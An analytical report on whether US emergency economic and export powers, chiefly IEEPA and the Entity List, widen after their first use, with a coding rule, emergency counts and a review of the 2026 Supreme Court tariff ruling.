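# Whether emergency economic and export powers expand after their first use, and what predicts it

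## The powers, and how to tell whether one has widened

The United States government has several legal powers to restrict private dealings across its borders for security or foreign policy reasons. It can freeze the assets of a foreign government or an individual, stop an American company from exporting a product, and block a foreign buyer from taking over an American firm. Officials usually first used these powers on a small scale, against one country or one kind of danger. Some of the powers later spread to targets that nobody had mentioned at the start, while others stayed roughly the same size and a few shrank.

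Forecasters care which of these outcomes is usual because a new case has just begun. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models already in use. The law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the requirement on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). One order and one withdrawal are too little to forecast from, so the best evidence about what follows a first use is the decades of history behind the older powers. But a power can grow in one respect and not in another, so two people reading the same history will disagree about whether it grew unless they first agree on what counts as growth.

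### Four powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is at the centre of modern US sanctions. The President invokes it by declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, each new threat needs a new declaration. The President may then block or ban almost any transaction in which a foreign country or national has an interest, though not personal communications, ordinary travel, most gifts of food and medicine, or books, films and other informational material. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions, mostly by designation, which means naming a person, firm or body as subject to sanctions. Americans must then freeze that party's property and stop dealing with it. Congress can end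 an emergency, but it needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto, because the Supreme Court ruled out an easier procedure. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, found that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency. Courts can also rule that an action falls outside the statute, as the Supreme Court did on 20 February 2026 when it held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

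The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology ("dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Some of the restrictions depend on the item and its destination, while those of the Entity List depend on the recipient. The list names foreign parties that officials reasonably believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Anyone who wants to send a listed party the items stated in its entry needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Under BIS's current rule, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally chooses the names. A listed firm can ask the committee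 to remove it, and the written reply is the agency's final decision. After that, the firm would have to persuade a court that BIS had gone beyond the statute, or persuade Congress to change the statute.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), it reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, some smaller foreign stakes in firms that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain foreign purchases of real estate. It can clear a deal, attach conditions, or send it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision, so a losing buyer can challenge the procedure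 but has little scope to challenge the result.

Encryption controls are export rules for software and hardware that scramble data so that outsiders cannot read it. They had no statute of their own. The State Department ran them as part of its arms-export rules until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and the EAR. Because the rules applied based on the item, they could stop an American company from selling a product to a harmless customer in a friendly country. They could also stop a programmer from sending source code abroad, which programmers challenged in court as a limit on free speech. The rules still exist, but with broad exceptions. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software* (2016) allows exports of publicly available encryption source code.

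In export control, a licence is official permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Because the agency can refuse, a licence requirement often works as a ban. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this as an export in *§ 734.13 Export* (2025), so an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a French colleague may legally have exported it to France. An "is informed" letter is a private letter in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. BIS need not publish the letter or write to anyone else. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the June 2026 order took this form.

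### Six dimensions

A power can widen in more than one direction, so the measure used from here on has six dimensions.

- Legal grounds are the reasons for which the government may act, together with the kinds of restraint that it reads the law as allowing. BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 over a single worry, the diversion of exports to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) later added activities contrary to national security or foreign policy in general.
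- Kinds of target are the sorts of party affected. Presidents at first aimed IEEPA at foreign states and governments, and later at terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court.
- Kinds of item are the things or dealings affected: goods, software, technology, payments, investments.
- Territorial reach means the countries whose people or goods a measure covers, and whether it follows goods made abroad. A second country counts as an extension. So does a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US control because someone used US technology to make them.
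- Duration is how long a measure lasts compared with the end date that the government first gave it.
- Legal form runs from a private letter through an order and a published rule to a statute.

Legal form needs separate treatment because it can change while everything else about a power stays the same. Before ECRA, Presidents had kept the EAR in force for years by renewing an IEEPA emergency annually. Congress then wrote the system into permanent law, which essentially preserved the status quo for exporters, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Writing an existing power into statute, or codification, does not widen the power but makes it harder to undo. Only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas Commerce withdrew the June 2026 requirement after 18 days.

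### Scope on paper, use, and persistence

A power's scope is what the texts in force allow, and its use is how often officials apply it. The two can move in opposite directions, though people often confuse them. CFIUS reviewed 440 transactions in 2022, 325 in 2024 and 347 in 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy in 2025* (2026). Congress did not cut the committee's jurisdiction in those years. The caseload depends heavily on how many deals foreign buyers make.

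The reverse happened in the autumn of 2025. BIS's Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September, extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms, which brought many more companies under the restrictions without adding their names to the list. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The length of the list reflected neither the expansion nor the suspension.

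A long-running emergency has not necessarily widened, because its legal basis can stay in force for decades with little or nothing happening under it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that President Carter declared a second emergency over Iran in April 1980, then revoked its prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency itself in effect. A House committee wrote in 1977, in a passage The Fulcrum has quoted, that an emergency should end when the facts behind it no longer hold. In practice, IEEPA emergencies often last nearly ten years, and the first, from November 1979, is still in effect. Their persistence is a good reason to worry about oversight.

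### Why raw counts mislead

Many arguments that these powers have grown rely on counting emergencies. Steil, in *What is an "International Emergency," and Who Gets to Decide?*, points to the number of ongoing IEEPA emergencies, which has climbed since the mid-1980s. That number is not a clear measure of how much the powers have widened, because the statute requires a new declaration for each new threat. A President can add five to the count by sanctioning five small groups for five different reasons, but may add none by stretching an existing emergency to cover a whole economy.

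Net totals also leave out the emergencies that have ended. Casey and colleagues counted 69 IEEPA emergencies declared by January 2024, with 39 still in force. Their September 2025 update lists 77 declared and 46 in force. Presidents had declared eight more, but the number in force rose by only seven, so one must have ended in between. In all, 31 of the 77 have ended, or 40 per cent. The share was about the same for national emergencies of all kinds in February 2019, when Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported a tabulation of 30 in effect and 21 no longer in effect.

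Counting the names on a list is a worse measure of whether a power has widened. When a listed firm reopens under another name, officials add the new name, so the list grows although the government is still targeting the same people. BIS sometimes lists a bare address, because several listed firms share it or because it does not know who is there, so a single entry may stand for one company or a dozen. An entry may require a licence for every item subject to the EAR or for only a few. Sanctions lists understate the reach of sanctions, which under OFAC's "50 percent rule" also bind unlisted companies that designated persons own by half or more (International Trade Insights, 2025). Net counts also hide removals. BIS took a Chinese entity off the Entity List when it suspended the Affiliates Rule, for example (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).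 A year with fifty additions and forty removals shows the same net change as a year with ten additions and no removals.

### The coding rule

The rule therefore looks at scope, and uses counts only as supporting evidence.

A first use is the first time the government applies a given legal power to anyone, or to a new kind of thing. Passing a statute is not a use. Time since first use is counted from the date of the letter, order or rule, even if the public learns of it later. One statute can have several first uses. IEEPA had one in 1979, when the government froze Iranian assets, and another in 2025, when it imposed tariffs.

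A first use is narrow if the government limited it in at least two of three ways: to one stated ground, to one target or closed group of targets, or to one item or class of items. A letter to one company about two AI models is narrow by this test, even though it covers customers worldwide.

A narrow first use has widened if, within ten years, the government applied the power beyond its original scope on at least one of the first five dimensions. If officials write a broader rule but never apply it, the case is recorded as widened on paper only. If they apply the original scope more often, to more firms of the same kind from the same country for the same reason, the case is recorded as widened in use, along with the count, but this does not make the answer a yes. Duration counts only where the government went past an end date it had set itself, so the routine yearly renewal of an IEEPA emergency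 is persistence, not widening. A change of legal form alone is codification, which is noted but not scored. The ten-year window is somewhat arbitrary, chosen because it is long enough to include a change of President. A case less than ten years old that has not yet widened is recorded as open, not as a no.

A power has contracted on net if, at the ten-year mark, or today for a younger case, it reaches less far than at its first use on some dimension and no further on any other. A power that has been repealed, revoked or defeated in court counts as reaching nothing. The same case can widen and then contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), President Trump first invoked IEEPA for tariffs on 1 February 2025, against Canada, Mexico and China, largely over illicit drugs. Two months later he extended them to almost all trading partners,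 citing trade deficits, and the Court's ruling in February 2026 ended both sets. This case is coded as a narrow first use that widened, with a net contraction.

This test is lenient, since one extra country is enough to pass it. That favours the ratchet hypothesis, the idea that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Selection bias favours it too, because the powers people remember are the ones that grew. The report therefore gives the number of dimensions on which each case widened, and marks cases that widened only in duration so that stricter readers can exclude them.

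### An invented case

Suppose a Port Security Act of 2001 lets the Secretary of Transportation forbid American ports to use foreign equipment that might leak shipping data. Nobody uses this power until May 2004, when the Secretary writes privately to one port and bans crane software from one firm in country A for two years. In 2006 the Secretary renews the ban with no end date. In 2007 the firm reopens under a different name, and the Secretary bans the new name too. In 2009 the department publishes a rule that adds cargo scanners, and in 2011 it uses the rule to ban scanners from a firm in country B. In 2012 an American company buys the crane-software business, and the Secretary lifts the bans on both of the firm's names.

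| Dimension | First use, May 2004 | By May 2014 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds | Leaks of shipping data | Leaks of shipping data | No change |
| Kinds of target | Foreign equipment firm | Foreign equipment firms | No change |
| Kinds of item | Crane software | Crane software, scanners | Widened on paper 2009, applied 2011 |
| Territorial reach | Country A | Countries A and B | Widened 2011 |
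| Duration | Two years | No end date | Widened 2006 |
| Legal form | Private letter | Published rule | Codified 2009 |

The first use was narrow on all three points, and the power widened on three of the five scored dimensions. The number of names under a ban was one in both May 2004 and May 2014, so counting names alone would have shown no change. If a court in 2013 had thrown out the rule and every ban, the case would still count as widened, and also as a net contraction. If the renamed firm of 2007 had been the only later event, the list would have doubled, but the power would not count as widened.

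## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, from the Iran freeze to tariffs

### The law it replaced

Congress wrote IEEPA to rein in an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Presidents had stretched for decades. Congress passed that Act in October 1917, during the First World War, and most of it concerned enemy countries and the people who lived or did business in them. But Section 5(b) let the President regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold and currency, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and any foreign country. Congress ended many other war powers in 1921 but kept this Act because the government still held a large amount of seized foreign property.

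In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used Section 5(b), in his first act as President, to close every bank in the country for four days. The country was at peace and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Casey and colleagues call his authority dubious, and President Hoover's Attorney General had seen only a "shoe string" of legal support for such an order. Three days later, Congress passed a law that approved what Roosevelt had done and extended Section 5(b) from wartime to any national emergency that a President declared. The House had no copies of the bill, so members listened to the Speaker read a draft aloud and passed it after 38 minutes of debate.

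Later Presidents used a few emergency declarations for many purposes. Truman declared an emergency in 1950 to impose sanctions on North Korea and China, and his successors relied on it for sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. In 1968 Johnson used the same emergency to limit American companies' investment abroad, a purpose unrelated to Korea. In 1971 Nixon declared a new emergency and put a 10 per cent surcharge on all dutiable imports. His proclamation did not name the Trading with the Enemy Act, since invoking it against allies would have been awkward. A federal appeals court nevertheless treated the Act as his authority and upheld the surcharge in *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975).

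A Senate committee reported in 1974 that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933, with four declarations in effect. Harold Maier, a law professor, told the House that Congress had helped turn Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act into a general grant of power by approving each broad reading after the fact. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets the procedure for declaring and ending emergencies, and a 1977 law that limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and created IEEPA for other emergencies.

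IEEPA left out Section 5(b)'s powers to take ownership of foreign property (vesting), seize records, and regulate purely domestic transactions. It also required a separate declaration for each threat. But its drafters copied the core of Section 5(b) nearly word for word, including the phrase "regulate ... importation" that the *Yoshida* court had just read as permitting a tariff.

### The threat test, the yearly renewal and the lost veto

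A President who finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" must tell Congress why the threat meets that description, and report again every six months. Neither IEEPA nor the National Emergencies Act defines the phrase, and no judge has to confirm the finding beforehand. Fred Bergsten, a Treasury official, told House members in 1977 that the wording would reserve the powers for true emergencies. Criminal defendants have since argued that it is so loose that it gives the President the power to make law. Every federal appeals court to decide that question has sided with the government, and the Second Circuit held that the test does limit the President's discretion. The limit appears slight in practice, since Casey and colleagues calculate that Presidents have declared about 1.5 IEEPA emergencies a year since 1990.

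An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice renewing it. In June 2012 the Obama administration missed the deadline for an emergency that protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. President Obama declared a new emergency four days later, restoring the restrictions. According to the Brennan Center, the 1995 Iran emergency also technically lapsed for two months, because President Obama renewed it early, in January 2017, and President Trump did not issue the next notice until March 2018. Renewal has therefore not worked as a yearly test of whether the threat still exists.

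The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot cancel executive action this way and must pass a measure and send it to the President. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution. Because the President can veto one, opponents of an emergency in practice need two thirds of both houses to end it.

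The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. From 1976 until 2019 Congress never voted to end one. In 2019 it passed a resolution to end the emergency on the southern border, which President Trump vetoed. From then until January 2024 members introduced 15 such resolutions, five of them against IEEPA emergencies. The only one that ended an emergency was the Covid-19 resolution, which President Biden signed in April 2023, and that emergency did not rest on IEEPA.

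### From one government to named individuals

President Carter first used IEEPA on 14 November 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. This first use was narrow, as Executive Order 12170 rested on one ground and blocked only the property of the Iranian government. In April 1980 Carter issued further orders that stopped nearly all trade and payments with Iran. Reagan then used IEEPA against Nicaragua and South Africa in 1985, Libya in 1986 and Panama in 1988.

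By November 1989, ten years after its first use, IEEPA had expanded in its legal grounds, its kinds of target (from a government's property to a whole country's commerce), the kinds of dealing it covered, and its territorial reach. Duration can't serve as a measure of expansion here because Carter had set no end date. The sanctioning of individuals, for which IEEPA is best known, came later.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush declared the first emergency that named no country as its subject, over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. In January 1995 President Clinton extended IEEPA to terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, and that October he extended it to Colombian drug traffickers. The October order named people in an annex and let the Treasury add anyone who played a significant role in the drug trade, materially helped a listed trafficker, or was owned or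 controlled by a listed person. Later orders copied this new method, which let officials add targets without going back to the President.

These orders covered foreign persons. In June 2001 President George W. Bush dropped the word "foreign" from an order on people who threatened peace in the western Balkans, so the Treasury could freeze American citizens' assets too. His order on terrorism that September could also reach people and groups that were not foreign. A month later Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government block assets while it was still investigating, show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side, and take ownership of property in cases of armed attack or hostilities. The last provision restored part of the vesting power that Congress had withheld in 1977. By early 2024 a President had apparently used it only once, in March 2003,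 to take Iraqi government assets for reconstruction in Iraq.

Later emergencies dealt with transnational crime (2011), cyber attacks (2015), human rights abuse and corruption (2017) and foreign interference in elections (2018). In June 2020 President Trump declared one against people associated with the International Criminal Court. President Biden ended it in April 2021, and Trump declared a new one in February 2025. Both declarations followed from Trump's view of the court, not from a new type of threat, and he needed only one order to restore the extension of the powers that Biden had withdrawn.

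### Export controls, technology and investment

Some Presidents used IEEPA to continue export controls when Congress let the Export Administration Act expire. The Commerce Department had controlled exports of dual-use goods under that Act. When it lapsed in 1983, President Reagan declared an emergency based largely on the lapse itself, finding that without the Act, foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods was an extraordinary threat. Nixon and Ford had used the Trading with the Enemy Act in the same way.

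Every later President did the same whenever the Act lapsed, and the emergency that President George W. Bush declared for this purpose in August 2001 is still in effect. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent export control statute but left three sections of the old Act in place, to operate through IEEPA. Courts mostly accepted the arrangement, except where the government wanted something that IEEPA itself does not confer. One district court threw out conspiracy provisions of the lapsed regime, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a President cannot use IEEPA to give a court jurisdiction.

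In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over technology that "foreign adversaries" design, make or supply. Earlier orders had mostly blocked a person's property, but this one let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in a whole class of products and services if they posed an undue risk of sabotage. Trump first used this power in August 2020, against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Judges blocked both measures and President Biden withdrew them, but he kept the underlying emergency and added to it. The power expanded despite these failed first uses, as Commerce later applied it to software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and to Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

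In August 2023 President Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in certain sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". These controls reversed the usual direction by restricting Americans sending their own money abroad, as Johnson's had in 1968. Congress has since codified outbound investment controls, which will keep them in place even if a President ends the emergency. Whether they widen is still an open question under the ten-year rule.

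In 2020 President Trump declared two other emergencies that had very little effect, one over foreign equipment in the electricity grid and one over imports of critical minerals. President Biden suspended the grid order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Brennan Center finds no renewal of either emergency. Accounts of how IEEPA grew tend to omit both.

### Tariffs

Tariffs were the largest extension of IEEPA, and President Trump threatened them six years before anyone imposed them. On 30 May 2019 he announced that he would use the Act to put a 5 per cent tariff on all goods from Mexico and raise it every month until migration fell. He suspended the plan on 7 June, three days before it was due to start. Casey and colleagues noted in January 2024 that no President had imposed a tariff under IEEPA, but that the statute's similarity to the Trading with the Enemy Act suggested that one could.

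After the February 2025 tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China and the near-worldwide ones in April, Trump quickly imposed tariffs under other emergencies. When he ended his IEEPA tariffs in February 2026, he had to modify measures under nine emergencies. Six dated from 2025 and 2026. The other three were older sanctions emergencies, over Iran (1995), Venezuela (2015) and Russia (2021), to which he had added new duties. Presidents had also used existing emergencies for new purposes before 1977.

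### The count

The figures below start from the Brennan Center's list of 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026 and leave out twelve. The list marks seven of these as not involving IEEPA. Two more, the January 2025 declarations on energy and the southern border, also rest on other laws. The other three built on existing emergencies: the April 1980 order on Iranian imports, a 2024 order on bulk personal data and a 2025 order on cybersecurity. An emergency counts as ended when a President terminated it, or on its first anniversary if no President renewed it. It counts as enlarged if the Brennan Center notes that a later order expanded it.

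| IEEPA emergencies, November 1979 to 24 June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Declared | 79 |
| Still in force | 42 to 46 (53 to 58 per cent) |
| Ended | 33 to 37 |
| Median length of the 33 that clearly ended | 4.9 years |
| Median length so far of all 79 | 6.7 years |
| Enlarged by a later order | 18 (23 per cent) |

The range arises because the list shows no 2026 renewal for four emergencies declared in January and February 2025, over drug cartels and over drugs crossing from Canada, Mexico and China. The total matches the 77 that Casey and colleagues counted by September 2025, plus two declared since. Their figure of 46 then in force looks slightly too high. The Brennan Center records that Presidents ended the emergencies over Zimbabwe, the West Bank and Syria between January 2024 and September 2025, which would leave 44.

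The median of 4.9 years understates how long an emergency lasts, because it leaves out every emergency that has not ended, including the oldest. The Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each ongoing emergency as lasting at least as long as it has so far, gives a median of about 19 years for these 79 emergencies. Emergencies have also grown longer, from an average of four years for those declared in the 1980s to 11 for the 1990s and 15 for the 2000s, according to Casey and colleagues (2024).

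The 33 endings overstate how often Presidents lifted the restrictions, because in at least eight cases a President moved the restrictions, or most of the subject matter, under another emergency. For example, President Trump revoked the 2004 Syria emergency on 30 June 2025 and expanded the 2019 Syria emergency in the same order.

The count of 18 expanded emergencies is a minimum, because it omits the first Iran emergency, which Carter's later orders widened greatly, and several others that the Brennan Center describes as "amended". One of the 18, the 1990 Iraq emergency, hardly belongs, because the order that expanded it called up military reservists. Of the 18, 14 were first expanded within ten years. Roughly a quarter of IEEPA emergencies have visibly grown after their declaration, while the power as a whole widened mostly through new declarations. A forecaster should therefore start from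 a much lower probability when asking whether a particular measure will grow than when asking whether the government will find new uses for the statute.

Presidents declared about seven national emergencies of all kinds per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Spokesman-Review. President Trump declared nine between 20 January and 30 July 2025, seven of them under IEEPA.

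### Information, TikTok and WeChat

Congress has amended IEEPA eight times. Five amendments changed the penalties and one, the PATRIOT Act, added powers. The other two, in 1988 and 1994, reduced the President's powers. Known as the Berman Amendment after their sponsor, Representative Howard Berman, they bar the President from regulating, directly or indirectly, trade in information and informational materials such as publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. The original Act already protected personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

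The Berman Amendment faced its hardest test in 2020, when Commerce listed the dealings with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that it would forbid, including carrying the app in app stores. In *Marland v. Trump*, TikTok creators argued that their videos were protected informational materials. The government replied that it was regulating only business dealings between companies and that any burden on users was incidental. The judge disagreed because the measures would stop users from exchanging videos at all and Congress had deliberately put the word "indirectly" into the statute. A second judge reached the same conclusion in TikTok's own suit. That judge also rejected the argument that users' messages had value because they made the platform more valuable. Accepting it would have left the protection for personal communications meaningless.

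WeChat's users won on a different ground, the First Amendment. The judge found that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, and that the government could have protected its security with narrower measures, such as banning WeChat from government devices.

All three rulings were preliminary injunctions. The government appealed, President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, and the appeals ended without a decision. So the rulings protected the two apps without setting a binding precedent. But in 2024 Congress passed a statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

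Other courts have read the exemption more narrowly. The Third Circuit accepted a Treasury rule that the exemption does not cover material that did not fully exist at the time of the deal, and upheld the conviction of a man who had marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian customers. A district court in Arizona upheld a rule that software subject to export controls does not qualify. That rule would matter if a President tried to use IEEPA against an AI model.

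People under sanctions have had even less success with other constitutional arguments. The Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity with a branch in Oregon, and over four years gave it only one document explaining why. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the charity's right to due process, but let the designation stand because it judged that a fair procedure would have produced the same result. The court did strike down a ban on joint advocacy with the charity, which the charity's allies had challenged.

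### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three, holding that the power to "regulate ... importation" does not include the power to tax it. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that people do not usually think of regulating as taxing, and that the government could not identify any other statute in which "regulate" carried that meaning. The same clause of IEEPA has eight other verbs, among them "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and none refers to raising revenue. The clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

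The government argued that a President who can ban imports outright must also be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. The majority answered that tariffs differ from the other powers in kind, not just in degree. It also declined to follow *Yoshida*, reasoning that a single limited opinion from a specialised appeals court had not settled the meaning of "regulate" so firmly that Congress must have adopted that meaning two years later.

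The six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to take a step of vast economic or political importance. Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it as well as the text, pointing out that no President had found a tariff power in IEEPA between 1977 and 2025. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Because neither group had five votes, the case does not decide how far the doctrine limits the President in foreign affairs.

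Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a common way of controlling imports, and that Congress would have understood IEEPA's words to include them because it wrote the statute in 1977, shortly after *Yoshida* had upheld Nixon's surcharge under the same words. He would not have applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute at all. The argument from 1977 is serious because the drafters knew what the words had just allowed and kept them. The majority's best answer is that Congress elsewhere delegates tariff power explicitly and limits the rate, the duration or the procedure.

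The ruling ended the use of IEEPA for tariffs and left the rest of the statute alone. The majority contrasted tariffs with earlier Presidents' sanctions, which it described as the sort of action the statute's other verbs allow. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, so importers kept paying for about a year after the first announcement. The Court did not say whether they would get refunds.

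President Trump responded the same day by ending the IEEPA tariffs and proclaiming new ones under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no President had used for tariffs before. Section 122 allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent, for at most 150 days, to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The government had told an appeals court in the same litigation that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits, which differ from balance-of-payments deficits. The surcharge could not run beyond July 2026 unless Congress extended it, whereas the IEEPA tariffs had no fixed end.

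Trump also kept one import measure based on IEEPA, the suspension of duty-free entry for parcels worth up to $800. On 24 March 2026 he renewed the trade-deficit emergency of April 2025, a month after the Court struck down the tariffs it was declared to support.

### Drift or chosen policy

Critics say this history shows a temporary power becoming permanent because nobody stopped it. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) calls on Congress and the courts to restrain the President, and quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Defenders reply that sanctions emergencies last because elected officials want the sanctions, and that renewing an emergency every year is just the legal way to keep them in place.

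The defenders have good evidence on sanctions. Congress first directed a President to use IEEPA in 1986, to help Haiti recover assets that its former ruler had allegedly stolen, and it waived the requirement to declare an emergency. It has since ordered sanctions through IEEPA in laws on Ukraine, Venezuela, North Korea and Nicaragua, among others. In 2017 it urged the executive to keep enforcing a 2005 order against people who spread weapons of mass destruction. When Reagan declared an emergency over South Africa in 1985, he did so partly to head off a bill with substantially similar restrictions that was already moving through Congress. Some lawmakers wanted more sanctions than the President did.

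The reply works less well for the newer uses. Congress had not called for tariffs under IEEPA in any statute, and members of three successive Congresses had introduced bills to prevent them. None passed, but that is weak evidence of consent, because after *Chadha* opponents of an emergency need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. The two emergencies over the International Criminal Court also began on a President's initiative, and a President ended the first.

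The reply also does not cover emergencies that have outlived the policy they served. President Obama terminated the main provisions of the 2003 Iraq emergency in 2014, but Presidents have renewed the emergency itself every year since. The 1979 Iran emergency remains in force largely to provide a legal basis for disputes over the Shah's assets. These two emergencies seem to continue more for administrative reasons than through drift or a decision to keep pressure on an adversary. A President could still attach new measures to them, as Trump did with the separate sanctions emergencies over Iran, Venezuela and Russia.

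## The Entity List, from weapons proliferation to general national security

IEEPA grew mostly through new declarations, each of which needed a President's signature. The Entity List has grown without presidential signatures. A committee of officials votes to add a foreign party, and BIS publishes the name in a rule that usually takes effect immediately.

### How a listing works

Commerce chairs this body, the End-User Review Committee. Its member departments can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. So one department can keep a firm on the list even if all the others want it removed.

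The committee must have specific facts to support its belief that a party is a threat, but need not show that anyone broke a law. ECRA also lets BIS act without first asking for public comment.

Each entry sets a licence requirement and a policy for reviewing licence applications. Under the strictest entries, exporters need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods they could ship to most other customers without one, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Exporters also lose most of the licence exceptions that would otherwise apply.

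A lot of trade can continue under a presumption of denial. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, officials complained that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. They put the number of new licences between April and December 2025 at 16. The comparison is partisan, but it shows that officials can greatly loosen or tighten a listing without editing the entry.

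BIS estimates that a request for removal takes 15 hours of paperwork. Under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, the committee is also supposed to check regularly whether each party still meets the criteria. Few parties are removed from the list. In *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) counted 3,547 additions and 69 removals in 405 official notices from 1997 to March 2025, or about 51 additions for every removal.

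### New grounds

The list began as a public version of the "is informed" letter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997), the agency could already tell exporters, either individually or by amending the regulations, that they needed a licence to supply certain parties. Publishing names let officials warn every exporter at once about a suspected weapons programme.

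The general national security and foreign policy grounds were added in August 2008, eleven and a half years after the list's first use. Under the ten-year rule, the list therefore does not count as having widened in its legal grounds. Nearly all of its growth came after the ten-year period ended in February 2007.

After 2008, officials could use the list for new purposes without amending the grounds again, because the general wording covered almost any purpose.

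| Reason for listing | First use | Later listings |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019, with 68 affiliates | 152 Huawei units by February 2021 |
| Repression in Xinjiang | October 2019, 28 Chinese bodies | More Chinese firms from 2020 |
| Island building in the South China Sea | August 2020, 24 Chinese companies | The state oil company CNOOC, January 2021 |
| Spyware | November 2021, four firms in Israel, Russia and Singapore | Intellexa and Cytrox companies in Europe, July 2023 |
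| Russia's actions in Ukraine | 2014 | Hundreds of firms a year from 2022 |

Others followed on each of these grounds, though not to the same extent. Huawei's listing shows that the official ground can differ from the real concern. BIS based the listing on an indictment that accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran. But American officials publicly argued that Huawei equipment gave the Chinese government a back door into phone networks, according to the Belfer Center's *United States Entity List*.

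The human rights ground also spread beyond China. In February 2024 BIS listed a firm for supplying Egypt with technology for censorship and surveillance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Entity List Export Restrictions Modified*. Listings for human rights and surveillance remain a small share of the total, at 3.6 per cent in Lei and colleagues' data.

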